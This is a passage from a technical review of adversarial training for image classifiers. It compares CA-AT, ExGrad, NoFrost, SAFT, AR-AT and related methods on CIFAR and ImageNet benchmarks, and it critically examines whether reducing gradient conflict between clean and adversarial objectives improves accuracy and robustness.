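Here θ is any other choice of weights, T is the number of training steps, and R is the regret, the amount by which the base learners' total losses exceed the lowest possible ones. If each learner does well at its own task, R is small and so is the bound. The theorem assumes that the loss is a convex function of the weights, which guarantees that an average of two good solutions is also good. The loss of a deep network isn't convex, so the theorem is more useful for explaining the idea than the results.

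Those results come from networks trained from scratch, so they are not directly comparable with AutoLoRa's. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they were:

| Training method | ResNet-18: clean (%) | ResNet-18: AutoAttack (%) | WRN-32-10: clean (%) | WRN-32-10: AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images only | 84.32 | 44.37 | 87.32 | 46.11 |
| Hybrid loss, one network | 87.34 | 40.06 | 89.27 | 44.81 |
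| TRADES, β = 1 | 87.88 | 40.32 | 87.20 | 49.81 |
| Generalist++, clean and adversarial learners | 89.09 | 46.07 | 91.03 | 52.91 |
| Generalist++, two adversarial learners | 86.94 | 46.24 | 88.10 | 53.29 |

(WRN-32-10 is a wider and deeper residual network than ResNet-18.)

The comparison with the hybrid loss is the most informative because both methods train on the same two objectives. With the ResNet-18, separate learners gained 1.75 points of clean accuracy and 6.01 points of robust accuracy over the hybrid loss. Unlike the hybrid loss, they also improved on purely adversarial training in both measures.

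The extra computation is modest. With a ten-step attack, an adversarial update takes roughly 11 forward and backward passes, and the clean learner adds one more. Memory is a bigger concern, because training requires storing three sets of weights.

On harder datasets the gain in robustness was smaller. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 version gained 2.87 points of clean accuracy over purely adversarial training but only 0.09 points under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255 gained 1.46 points of clean accuracy and 0.92 points of robust accuracy. The ImageNet test used 5,000 images, so the gain in robust accuracy corresponds to 46 images.

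The last row of the table raises a doubt about the explanation. Neither learner in that version trained on clean images. One trained on the usual perturbations, and the other on perturbations whose overall length (the ℓ₂ norm) was capped. This version was as robust as the one with a clean learner, so the gain in robustness does not depend on separating clean from adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was also higher than that of purely adversarial training, by 2.62 points for the ResNet-18. The clean learner accounts for the rest of the gain in clean accuracy.

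Weight averaging is a plausible alternative source of the gains. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that averaging a network's weights over the course of training can improve both clean and robust accuracy, and the global learner is such an average. Testing a single hybrid network with the same averaging would show how much the separation contributes, but their main comparison doesn't include one.

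## The view that no separate branch is needed

Dual BN, separate tokens and AutoLoRa all give the clean and adversarial objectives some parameters of their own. Other researchers keep a single network with a single mode and instead change the loss, the rule for combining gradients, the architecture, or the choice of weights to update. If one of these changes works as well as a branch, the extra parameters aren't necessary.

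The case for this view rests mostly on five methods. The papers on two of them, a KL loss and a network without normalization layers, compare them directly with dual BN. The other three papers compare their methods only with networks that use the same parameters for clean and adversarial images.

### A loss that ties the two predictions together

Zhang and colleagues proposed the simplest alternative. They kept their one-BN network and the hybrid loss at 16/255 but added a KL term between the predictions on clean and perturbed images.

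| Network | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One BN | 93.70 | 29.86 | 0.48 |
| One BN with KL term | 68.86 | 33.61 | 23.60 |
| Dual BN, robust mode | 61.84 | 31.67 | 22.51 |
| Dual BN, clean mode | 94.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The KL network beats dual BN's robust mode by 7.0 points in clean accuracy and 1.1 points under AutoAttack. The robustness gain is doubtful, because the paper's other figure for dual BN, 23.14%, would cut the lead to about half a point. The gain in clean accuracy is too large to dismiss on those grounds. However, the KL network's clean accuracy is still far below the 94.18% of dual BN's clean mode, so it replaces only the robust mode.

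Without the KL term, the network classifies 94% of clean images correctly but only 30% of perturbed ones, so it must often give very different predictions for the clean and perturbed copies of an image. The KL term penalizes these differences. The large drop in clean accuracy suggests that the network stopped using many of its fragile features.

The result comes from one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the comparison does not include dual BN with the same KL term. A similar experiment suggests that a branch could still help. Waseda and colleagues identify gradient conflict as one of two problems with penalties that pull clean and perturbed images together. In a network that already had such a penalty, adding a second set of BN layers raised both clean and robust accuracy.

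### Turning the update towards the clean gradient

If conflicting gradients cause the tradeoff, a program could correct the conflict directly at each training step. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, argue that a fixed weighted average of the two losses gives a poor tradeoff for this reason. They measure the conflict between the clean gradient g_c and the adversarial gradient g_a as:

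μ = ‖g_c‖ · ‖g_a‖ · (1 − cos(g_c, g_a))

The quantity μ is zero when the gradients point the same way or when either one vanishes. It depends on the gradients' lengths as well as the angle between them. Two gradients of length 10 with a cosine of 0.9 give μ = 10, while two of length 1 that point in opposite directions give μ = 2. So μ can fall simply because the losses have flattened out.

Xue and colleagues prove that an upper bound on μ grows with the square of the perturbation budget. For a small perturbation δ, the adversarial gradient is approximately:

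g_a ≈ g_c + Hδ

H describes how the clean gradient changes when the pixels change. Substituting this into the definition gives μ ≤ ½‖Hδ‖², and doubling δ quadruples the right-hand side. (For a budget that caps each pixel value separately, they also let the bound grow with the square of the number of pixel values, although their argument needs only the number itself.)

The conflict may never reach this upper bound, and H changes as the network trains. Xue and colleagues therefore also trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten ones from twos, a task simple enough that the best attack can be computed exactly. As the attack budget grew, μ rose nearly in proportion to its square, while clean and robust accuracy fell. A larger budget makes the task harder anyway, so we can't conclude from the drop in accuracy that the conflict does harm.

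Their training rule, CA-AT, starts by computing both gradients for a batch and the cosine φ between them. The user sets a threshold γ, such as 0.8, and the program updates the weights with:

g* = g_a + k · g_c, if φ ≤ γ

g* = g_c, if φ > γ

k = (‖g_a‖ / ‖g_c‖) · [γ√(1 − φ²) − φ√(1 − γ²)] / √(1 − γ²)

The formula for k adds just enough of the clean gradient to make the cosine between g* and g_c equal to γ. With γ = 0.8 and gradients of equal length, k is 0.65 when φ is 0.5, 1.33 when φ is 0 and 1.65 when φ is −0.5. When the gradients are more closely aligned than the threshold, the program uses only the clean gradient.

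The rule explicitly favours clean accuracy. With γ = 0.8, any φ below −0.6 produces an update that points against the adversarial gradient, so a small step raises the adversarial loss. Xue and colleagues motivate the rule with the case where the two gradients are equal and opposite, so an ordinary average is zero and training stops. The rule also fails in this case, because k equals 1 and its update is zero.

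They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 with γ = 0.8 and compared it with an equal-weight hybrid loss. AutoPGD is AutoAttack's version of PGD.

| Test | Hybrid loss (%) | CA-AT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 82.39 | 86.59 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 47.03 | 74.42 |
| PGD, 32/255 | 38.77 | 70.33 |
| AutoPGD, 8/255 | 39.96 | 63.01 |
| AutoPGD, 32/255 | 15.89 | 44.55 |

A gain of 27 points under PGD would be extraordinary, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Quadrupling the budget lowers CA-AT's accuracy by only four points, which suggests that the network's gradients point the attack in the wrong direction. In the 2024 version of the paper, by Xue, Wang and colleagues, the same network has 35.17% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than half its accuracy under PGD. Raising γ to 0.9 increases clean accuracy to 90.09% but lowers accuracy under AutoAttack to 24.72%.

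Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 separates only the normalization statistics. On the same dataset and budget, its clean mode beat CA-AT at γ = 0.8 by 2.6 points on clean images and 7.8 points under AutoAttack. The training recipes differ, so this rough comparison cannot replace a controlled test, but it does not support the idea that CA-AT makes a branch unnecessary.

The 2024 version mentions a possible source of the inflated PGD results. To increase robustness, Xue and colleagues switched off the running means and variances in batch normalization. In common software, each batch normalization layer then uses the statistics of the test batch, so the function under attack changes as the attack alters the images. The hybrid baseline probably used the same setting, but the two networks may not benefit equally from it.

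To rule out misleading gradients, they ran Square Attack, which uses no gradients. CA-AT with γ = 0.8 scored 73.44% and the hybrid loss 68.08%. But an ordinarily trained network scored 70.30% in the same test, and such networks have almost no robustness at this budget under strong attacks. The attack was therefore too weak to rule out misleading gradients. Under a targeted attack that limits the overall length of the perturbation, CA-AT gained only 0.3 points at the smallest budget and lost 1.5 at the next.

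On CIFAR-100, Xue and colleagues compared the methods under AutoAttack and reported that CA-AT still performed best, but by a smaller margin than on CIFAR-10. They present these results as plots of clean against robust accuracy.

The fine-tuning experiments are closer to the setting of AutoLoRa. Xue and colleagues took a Swin transformer with adversarial pretraining, froze most of it, and trained a small module called an adapter in each layer. The clean and adversarial gradients both pass through the same adapters. CA-AT gave better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than the weighted average on datasets of birds, dog breeds and CIFAR images. Its advantage was clearest on birds and dogs, and was smaller on a standard vision transformer.

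In the adapter experiments, Xue and colleagues tested the baseline with just three weightings: clean images only, adversarial images only, and an equal mixture. A finer search over the weight might have narrowed the gap. They also didn't compare CA-AT with dual BN, AutoLoRa or any other design that gives each objective its own parameters.

### Subtracting the clean gradient

*ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recommends nearly the opposite. Its method often gives the clean gradient a negative weight. It also chooses the weights by testing how each gradient affects the network, rather than by the angle between the gradients.

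ExGrad combines the usual clean and adversarial gradients with a third from adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), an existing method. AWP shifts the weights slightly to raise the loss on adversarial images, computes the gradient at the shifted weights, and applies it to the original weights. The aim is a network whose robustness does not depend on precise weight values.

For each batch, the program perturbs the images, computes the three gradients, and takes a trial step along each from the same starting weights. A trial step is a tenth the size of a normal one. After each, the program measures the change in the margin on the adversarial images, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, and then undoes the step. It uses the measurements to choose three coefficients and makes one real update:

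g = β_clean · g_clean + β_adv · g_adv + β_awp · g_awp

β_clean + β_adv + β_awp = 1

β_clean² + β_adv² + β_awp² ≤ R²

The solver searches for coefficients that raise the predicted margins, with more weight on images that the network misclassifies or nearly misclassifies. For fixed measurements, this small problem has a single best value that an ordinary search can find. The radius R limits how far the coefficients can move from equal weights, but they need not be positive.

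With R = 0.8, the clean coefficient was already negative for 58% of batches in the first epoch of training on CIFAR-10, and the share soon approached 100%. The solver's target includes only adversarial margins, not clean accuracy, which makes this result less surprising.

The limit on the coefficients also seems to determine how much of the clean gradient the solver subtracts. When R = 1, the clean coefficient cannot go below −0.333. Ye and colleagues report an average of −0.326 at their best checkpoints, almost at the limit.

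An update with a negative coefficient on the clean gradient can still lower the clean loss, because the other two gradients usually point partly in the same direction as the clean one and can outweigh the subtraction. Over the last 50 epochs, the update had a negative component along the clean gradient in no batches at R = 0.8, in 0.9% at R = 1.0 and in 22.3% at R = 1.2.

Ye and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-4 from scratch and averaged the results of three runs. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

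| Dataset | Method | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial images only | 83.00 | 53.41 | 49.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | AWP | 82.62 | 56.48 | 51.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 83.75 | 56.51 | 51.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | ExGrad, R = 1.0 | 81.19 | 58.95 | 50.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial images only | 53.69 | 28.82 | 24.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | AWP | 53.96 | 31.28 | 25.78 |
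| CIFAR-100 | ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 57.80 | 32.71 | 27.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | ExGrad, R = 1.0 | 54.32 | 32.99 | 27.63 |
| ImageNet-100 | Adversarial images only | 75.86 | 49.31 | 44.81 |
| ImageNet-100 | AWP | 73.02 | 49.09 | 43.21 |
| ImageNet-100 | ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 73.53 | 50.81 | 45.36 |
| ImageNet-100 | ExGrad, R = 1.0 | 71.24 | 50.61 | 45.57 |

The CIFAR-100 results are the best evidence that combining gradients can improve both clean and robust accuracy in one network. At R = 0.8, ExGrad beats AWP by 3.84 points on clean images and 1.75 points under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the AutoAttack gain at R = 0.8 is 0.18 points, less than the variation between runs. On ImageNet-100, ordinary adversarial training has better clean accuracy than AWP or ExGrad and is within a point of ExGrad under AutoAttack.

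To isolate the effect of subtraction, Ye and colleagues fixed the clean coefficient on CIFAR-10 and let the solver choose the other two. Lowering the coefficient from 0.1 through 0 to −0.2 raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 55.53% to 57.40% but reduced clean accuracy from 84.91% to 81.17%, so it moved the model along a tradeoff between the two. They report only PGD results for this test, and in the main results on CIFAR-10, raising R from 0.8 to 1.0 improved accuracy under PGD but lowered it under AutoAttack. It is therefore still unclear whether subtraction itself gives robustness that survives strong attacks.

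Other controls show that the clean coefficient doesn't fully explain the results. The full method at R = 1 reached 58.95% accuracy under PGD. Removing the AWP gradient lowered this to 53.37%, and removing the clean gradient lowered it to 56.44%. Using the average coefficients throughout training gave 58.35%, so choosing new ones for every batch added only 0.6 points. Scaling every update to the length of the AWP gradient made little difference, which rules out step size as the main explanation.

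Training takes 1.45 times as long as with AWP, but the finished network is no larger or slower. Ye and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint by its PGD accuracy on the test images, so the robust accuracies are somewhat inflated. They cite CA-AT but don't test it, and they include neither dual BN nor AutoLoRa.

CA-AT turns the adversarial update towards the clean gradient, while ExGrad pushes it away. Both papers report better robustness than their baselines. The evidence for ExGrad is stronger, but neither result fits the simple explanation that the two objectives' gradients only need to agree more.

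### Removing normalization layers

If batch normalization prevents one network from handling both clean and adversarial images, another remedy is to remove it. In *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, Wang and colleagues do this with NoFrost, which uses a version of ResNet that standardizes each layer's weights instead of its activations. NoFrost uses ordinary hybrid training with equal weight on the clean and adversarial losses, and every image takes the same path through the network.

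On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a budget of 8/255, the results were:

| Training | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoPGD (%) | Two-attack AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 76.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hybrid loss with batch normalization | 59.28 | 13.57 | 7.80 | 6.23 |
| TRADES | 49.25 | 14.80 | 9.20 | 6.66 |
| NoFrost | 74.06 | 22.45 | 11.96 | 9.36 |

(The paper's abstract gives NoFrost 23.56% under PGD, slightly more than the table does.)

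NoFrost has only two points less clean accuracy than ordinary training and is more robust than the other networks in all three tests. However, its robustness is low as a share of its clean accuracy. The last column uses a fast version of AutoAttack that runs two gradient-based attacks and omits FAB and Square Attack.

Wang and colleagues also compared NoFrost with dual BN, interpolating between dual BN's two sets of layers to trace its range from clean to robust mode. On a ResNet-26, NoFrost reached 70.13% accuracy on clean images and 6.34% under AutoPGD. Dual BN had 69.71% clean accuracy in clean mode but no robustness. At an interpolation that gave 6.27% robustness, its clean accuracy was 57.08%, about 13 points below NoFrost's. This is the most favourable direct comparison for the view that a separate branch is unnecessary.

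Rebuffi and colleagues object that removing batch normalization keeps clean accuracy high but weakens the network against stronger attacks. They cite a discussion on NoFrost's public code page but offer no experiment of their own.

The published figures give the objection some support. NoFrost's accuracy on ResNet-50 falls from 22.45% under PGD to 9.36% under the two-attack test, a relative drop of 58%. The hybrid network with batch normalization drops almost as much, by 54%, but NoFrost's lead over it shrinks from 8.9 percentage points to 3.1. Under Square Attack, with a limit of 400 queries per image, NoFrost scored 43.1%, while a method that trains on milder adversarial images scored 51.4%.

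The reason for NoFrost's success is also uncertain. If mixed batch statistics were the main problem, as Wang and colleagues believed, replacing batch normalization with instance normalization should help about as much as NoFrost does. On the ResNet-26, that replacement raised clean accuracy from 52.65% to 56.78%, but NoFrost reached 70.13%. Most of NoFrost's gain must come from something else in the architecture.

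Measurements of the trained networks suggest that NoFrost and dual BN help in different ways. Dual BN kept predictions the most stable. On 500 ImageNet images, the KL divergence between its predictions on clean and perturbed copies averaged 1.12, compared with 3.00 for NoFrost and 4.93 for hybrid training with one BN. NoFrost had the largest average margin in favour of the correct label, 0.47, compared with about 0.32 for the other two. A larger margin lets a prediction change more before the predicted label changes.

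### Updating only the weights that matter

A network can also share every parameter between the clean and adversarial objectives but train only a few of those parameters. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) looked for the weights with the largest gradients during adversarial fine-tuning. In a ViT-B transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the top 5% of weights accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient magnitude. The share was 61.9% on CIFAR-100 and 63.6% on Tiny-ImageNet, but only 43.2% for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

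To see whether the trained network depends on these weights, they set them to zero and retested it without further training:

| Weights set to zero | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04 | 43.60 |
| Random 5% | 81.83 | 39.48 |
| 5% with the largest adversarial gradients | 29.82 | 3.70 |

The selected weights are clearly important, but this test cannot show that they are specific to robustness, because clean accuracy also collapsed. A network that mislabels 70% of ordinary images can hardly classify them correctly under attack. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights matter to the whole network, but emphasize that robust accuracy fell by a larger proportion.

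SAFT measures the adversarial gradients for one epoch, selects the top 5% of weights in the attention and feed-forward layers, and freezes everything else. Adversarial fine-tuning then changes only the selected weights, which make up 3.6% of the whole ViT-B. The method adds no layers or side branches, so the finished network performs the same operations as the original.

They compared SAFT with full fine-tuning and with ordinary LoRA. All the networks had ordinary pretraining and no robustness at the start.

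| Dataset | Method | Clean (%) | AutoAttack, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Full fine-tuning | 85.04 | 41.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | LoRA | 79.51 | 38.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | SAFT | 82.55 | 41.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | Full fine-tuning | 64.14 | 22.58 |
| CIFAR-100 | LoRA | 60.78 | 19.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | SAFT | 62.60 | 21.80 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Full fine-tuning | 58.82 | 14.92 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LoRA | 55.53 | 4.89 |
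| Tiny-ImageNet | SAFT | 54.40 | 14.34 |

On all three datasets, SAFT is more robust than LoRA and nearly as robust as full fine-tuning, though its clean accuracy is lower than full fine-tuning's. Its lead over LoRA is widest on Tiny-ImageNet, where LoRA almost fails. Hua and colleagues had found that training a small set of parameters rarely made an ordinarily pretrained network robust. SAFT's results suggest that the choice of parameters matters as much as their number. Training only 1% of the weights still gave 40.82% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

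The most useful control keeps 5% of the weights trainable and changes how the program selects them. Every network in this test trained on CIFAR-10 with the same adversarial loss.

| How the program selected the 5% | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.32 | 11.92 |
| Largest pretrained weights | 38.32 | 22.18 |
| Largest gradients on clean images | 54.33 | 25.36 |
| Largest gradients on adversarial images | 82.55 | 44.41 |

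Selecting weights by clean gradients lowers clean accuracy by 28 points and robust accuracy by 19 points. The clean and adversarial selections share 31% of their weights, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the part specific to adversarial images. That is reasonable, but the size of the gap is puzzling because the shared weights make up about 1.5% of those searched, more than the 1% that was enough for SAFT to reach 43.71% under PGD-20. Perhaps the overlap misses the most important weights, or the clean selection makes training unstable.

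The selection also depends on when it is made, although Wang and colleagues' name for the selected weights, "robustness-critical parameters", suggests a fixed set. When they repeated the selection after ten epochs of training, only 56% of the original weights were selected again. The choice of attack made less difference, with overlaps of 83% to 92% between the resulting sets. SAFT keeps the original set throughout training. In their tests, it used about 1 GiB less peak memory than full fine-tuning but took the same time per step, because the program still has to compute every gradient.

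Most of these experiments use only adversarial images, so they have no clean objective to conflict with the adversarial one. The test with a TRADES loss is more relevant, because its clean and KL terms both update the same small set of weights. On CIFAR-10, SAFT reached 87.00% clean accuracy and 41.04% under AutoAttack, compared with 86.24% and 41.38% for full fine-tuning. Evidently, the two objectives can share a few well-chosen weights about as well as they can share all of them.

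The 31% overlap could equally well support a separate branch. If clean and adversarial images produce their largest gradients mostly in different weights, an engineer could assign each objective its own set of weights. Wang and colleagues don't try this. Their LoRA baselines send all images through a single path, so SAFT's lead over LoRA doesn't show how SAFT compares with AutoLoRa or dual BN.

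## Does reducing gradient conflict improve accuracy and robustness?

The case for AutoLoRa is that the clean and adversarial objectives pull shared weights in conflicting directions, that a separate branch removes this conflict, and that removing it improves the network. Negative gradient similarity is evidence only for the first claim. Even if a branch removes the conflict and the network improves, the improvement could have another cause.

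### A network with one weight

An invented example with a single weight w helps to separate these claims. Suppose the two losses are:

clean loss = (w − 1)²/2

adversarial loss = (w + 1)²/2

The clean loss is lowest at w = 1 and the adversarial loss at w = −1. Minimizing their sum gives w = 0, where each loss is 0.5. The gradients there are −1 and 1, so their cosine similarity is −1, the lowest possible value.

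When w is above 1 or below −1, both gradients have the same sign, and each step lowers both losses. The gradients conflict only between −1 and 1, where lowering one loss always raises the other, so this conflict doesn't mean that training has gone wrong.

Much the same is true of larger networks. Training on a sum of two losses stops when their gradients cancel, which means that both are zero or that they point in exactly opposite directions. Strong conflict late in training may therefore just show that the network has reached the tradeoff. (This applies to gradients over the whole training set. Xu and colleagues averaged the similarity over individual images, and that average need not reach −1.)

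We can now add an offset b that applies only to clean images, which makes the clean loss (w + b − 1)²/2. With w = −1 and b = 2, both losses are zero and the conflict is gone. But this works only if the network uses b for clean images and omits it for adversarial ones. Using b for every image gives an adversarial loss of 2, and never using it gives a clean loss of 2. The original tradeoff remains if the deployed network uses a single value for all images.

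AutoLoRa discards its branch before inference. In the example, discarding b leaves w at −1, with a total loss of 2, compared with 1 for the weight trained without a branch. Training therefore needs some other way to pull w towards the clean solution. AutoLoRa uses distillation, which the example can imitate with an extra term (λ/2)(w − 1)², where 1 is the output of the clean path. The weight then settles at:

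w = (λ − 1)/(λ + 1)

With λ = 1, this is 0, the same value the weight reached without a branch. With any other λ, ordinary training could reach the same result by weighting the clean loss λ times as much as the adversarial loss, so the discarded branch provides no benefit.

Real networks have non-convex losses and limited training time, and a teacher's soft labels carry information that this example leaves out. A discarded branch could help for any of these reasons, but separating the gradients is not enough by itself.

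### What the papers measure

Papers on this subject use "gradient conflict" for several different comparisons.

| Network | One gradient | The other gradient | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared baseline and TWINS, textures | Clean cross-entropy | KL between predictions on perturbed and clean images | About −0.55 to −0.30 |
| AutoLoRa, textures | Adversarial cross-entropy | KL between the ordinary path's perturbed prediction and the LoRA path's clean one | About 0.70 to 0.82 |
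| AR-AT's starting loss, CIFAR-10 | Sum of clean and adversarial cross-entropy | Distance between clean and perturbed representations | 0.06 |
| AR-AT's starting loss with a stop-gradient, CIFAR-10 | Sum of clean and adversarial cross-entropy | The same distance, with the clean representation held constant | 0.68 |

Waseda and colleagues built asymmetric representation-regularized adversarial training (AR-AT) around the second set of BNs described earlier. The two AR-AT figures come from a ResNet-18.

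These numbers cannot be compared directly. The rise from −0.4 for the baseline to 0.75 for AutoLoRa mostly reflects a change in which gradients were compared. The AR-AT figures are more comparable, although the stop-gradient also changes one of the two gradients. None of the four rows compares the gradient of the clean cross-entropy with that of the adversarial cross-entropy. In AR-AT, both losses are on the same side of the comparison, so the measurement cannot detect conflict between them.

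A gradient similarity near zero does not amount to conflict, because two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost perpendicular, and about half of their coordinates have opposite signs. Waseda and colleagues report that over 40% of parameters were in conflict under their starting loss, and around half in a test with different batch sizes, which is roughly what unrelated gradients would produce. Their measurements of TRADES are better evidence of conflict, because the similarity was negative in many layers.

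CA-AT uses a different measure of conflict, which also depends on the lengths of the gradients. Ye and colleagues take another approach in ExGrad, which uses trial steps.

### How AR-AT changes the gradients

AR-AT is useful here because Waseda and colleagues tested a change aimed at gradient conflict separately from a change to normalization. Their starting loss is:

α · CE(f(x̃), y) + β · CE(f(x), y) + γ · D(z̃, z)

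Here z and z̃ are the network's internal representations of the clean and perturbed images, and D is the cosine distance between them.

The gradient of the distance term has two parts. One moves the perturbed representation towards the clean one, which Waseda and colleagues describe as purification. The other moves the clean representation towards the perturbed one, which they describe as corruption. When they trained with only the corrupting part, its gradient conflicted strongly with the classification gradient. With only the purifying part, the conflict largely disappeared. They therefore put a stop-gradient, written sg, on the clean representation:

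D(z̃, sg(z))

Besides removing the corrupting part of the gradient, a stop-gradient can change how strongly the penalty acts on the weights, because the clean and adversarial representations share those weights. In a network with one weight w, an input of 1 and a perturbation of 0.1, the clean representation is z = w and the adversarial one is z̃ = 1.1w. If the distance is half the squared difference, the purifying part of the gradient is 0.11w and the corrupting part is −0.10w, so they sum to only 0.01w. Stopping the corrupting part makes the gradient eleven times as large, and the clean representation still moves whenever w does. AR-AT's cosine distance behaves differently, but a stop-gradient can still change both the size and the direction of its gradient.

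The next addition is a predictor h, a small network with two linear layers, trained to predict the clean representation from the perturbed one. Perturbed representations keep changing during training because the attack changes with the network. Waseda and colleagues hoped the predictor would absorb some of this variation. In their measurements, the perturbed representations changed less between epochs, and the gradients became smaller.

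The last addition is split BN, their name for using auxiliary BNs for clean images during training. With f_aux for the network that uses these layers and z_aux for its clean representation, the loss becomes:

α · CE(f(x̃), y) + β · CE(f_aux(x), y) + γ · D(h(z̃), sg(z_aux))

The full method also applies the distance term at several late layers and adjusts α and β during training. Waseda and colleagues left out both features when they tested the components.

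### The four-way comparison

The experiments covered every combination of stop-gradient and split BN on two datasets with two networks, without the predictor. WRN-34-10 is a large WideResNet. All robust accuracies are for a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Dataset and network | Added to the starting loss | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Nothing | 82.93 | 46.50 | 0.06 |
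| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Stop-gradient | 82.47 | 45.21 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Split BN | 84.35 | 47.96 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Both | 85.51 | 49.30 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | Nothing | 86.25 | 41.17 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | Stop-gradient | 86.60 | 42.04 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | Split BN | 87.13 | 47.31 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | Both | 88.27 | 47.98 | 0.23 |
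| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Nothing | 60.23 | 19.66 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Stop-gradient | 61.55 | 20.15 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Split BN | 62.41 | 22.45 | −0.03 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Both | 67.04 | 22.25 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | Nothing | 61.70 | 20.72 | −0.01 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | Stop-gradient | 61.82 | 19.76 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | Split BN | 62.72 | 24.32 | 0.00 |
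| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | Both | 67.87 | 24.46 | 0.22 |

The stop-gradient alone raised similarity in all four cases but did not consistently improve accuracy. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, similarity rose from 0.06 to 0.68, while clean accuracy fell by 0.46 points and robust accuracy by 1.29. Clean and robust accuracy both improved for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. In the remaining case, clean accuracy rose by 0.12 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.96. On average, clean accuracy rose by 0.3 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.2.

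By contrast, split BN alone improved both kinds of accuracy in all four cases, by an average of 1.4 points on clean images and 3.5 under AutoAttack, but never changed gradient similarity by more than 0.08. Its gains therefore didn't come from reducing the conflict that Waseda and colleagues measured.

Combining split BN with the stop-gradient gave the best results, except that on CIFAR-100 the ResNet-18 with split BN alone had 0.20 points higher robust accuracy. Adding the stop-gradient to a network that already had split BN raised clean accuracy by about one point on CIFAR-10 and about five on CIFAR-100. It changed robust accuracy by −0.20 to 1.34 points, so the benefit was mostly on clean images.

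In every case, the stop-gradient alone gave the highest similarity, but the combination had higher clean and robust accuracy, so similarity is a poor way to identify the best network here.

A larger test on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 included the predictor and measured accuracy under PGD-20. The four networks with split BN scored between 50.79% and 52.40%, and the four without it scored between 48.22% and 49.14%. Similarity ranged from 0.00 to 0.59 with split BN and from 0.00 to 0.68 without it. The best network used all three additions and had a similarity of 0.52. Removing the predictor from it raised similarity to 0.59 but lowered clean accuracy by 0.78 points and robust accuracy by 0.94 points.

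Some of these differences may be due to chance. Over five runs of the full method, the standard deviation of accuracy under AutoAttack was between 0.19 and 0.50 points, and the four-way comparison has no reported spread. Most of the gains from split BN are too large to be due to chance, but the robustness changes from the stop-gradient are less certain.

### Why the two changes might work together

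Waseda and colleagues acknowledge that reducing gradient conflict does not necessarily improve accuracy or robustness. In their view, it helps once split BN keeps each normalization layer from mixing two distributions. They found that the stop-gradient increases the distance between clean and perturbed features during training. Shared normalization statistics would then fit worse, which could cancel the benefit of reducing the conflict.

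The results fit this account, but its second half depends on the two-domain hypothesis, and Zhang and colleagues' work with recalibrated statistics is evidence against that hypothesis. Split batch normalization may instead help because it has a second set of affine parameters.

The stop-gradient may also help by weakening a penalty that was too strong. In the full method, the penalty weight γ was 30 for the ResNet-18 and 100 for the WideResNet. Training with the starting loss made the clean and perturbed representations almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9985. The full method gave a lower similarity, 0.9450, but better classification. A network can achieve high similarity by discarding information needed to tell classes apart. Lowering γ in the starting loss would test this explanation, but Waseda and colleagues varied γ only in the full method.

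Sharing parameters isn't always harmful. In another test, they varied how many layers the clean and adversarial paths shared. With the starting loss, robustness was better when the two paths were separate networks. With the stop-gradient, predictor and split BN, performance improved when the paths shared layers. They suggest that sharing makes the distance penalty act more directly on the final network.

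### A version of TRADES that resembles AutoLoRa

Waseda and colleagues also applied the stop-gradient and split BN to TRADES, creating Asym-TRADES. It sends clean images through auxiliary BNs and pulls the prediction on the perturbed image towards the clean prediction, which it treats as a constant. Unlike TRADES, it also includes a cross-entropy term on the perturbed image. Its loss has the same three components as AutoLoRa's, but Asym-TRADES uses auxiliary BNs instead of a LoRA branch.

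| Method, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 81.25 | 48.54 |
| Asym-TRADES | 85.62 | 48.58 |
| Asym-TRADES without the stop-gradient | 82.13 | 48.97 |
| Asym-TRADES without split BN | 80.90 | 49.93 |
| LBGAT | 85.50 | 49.26 |

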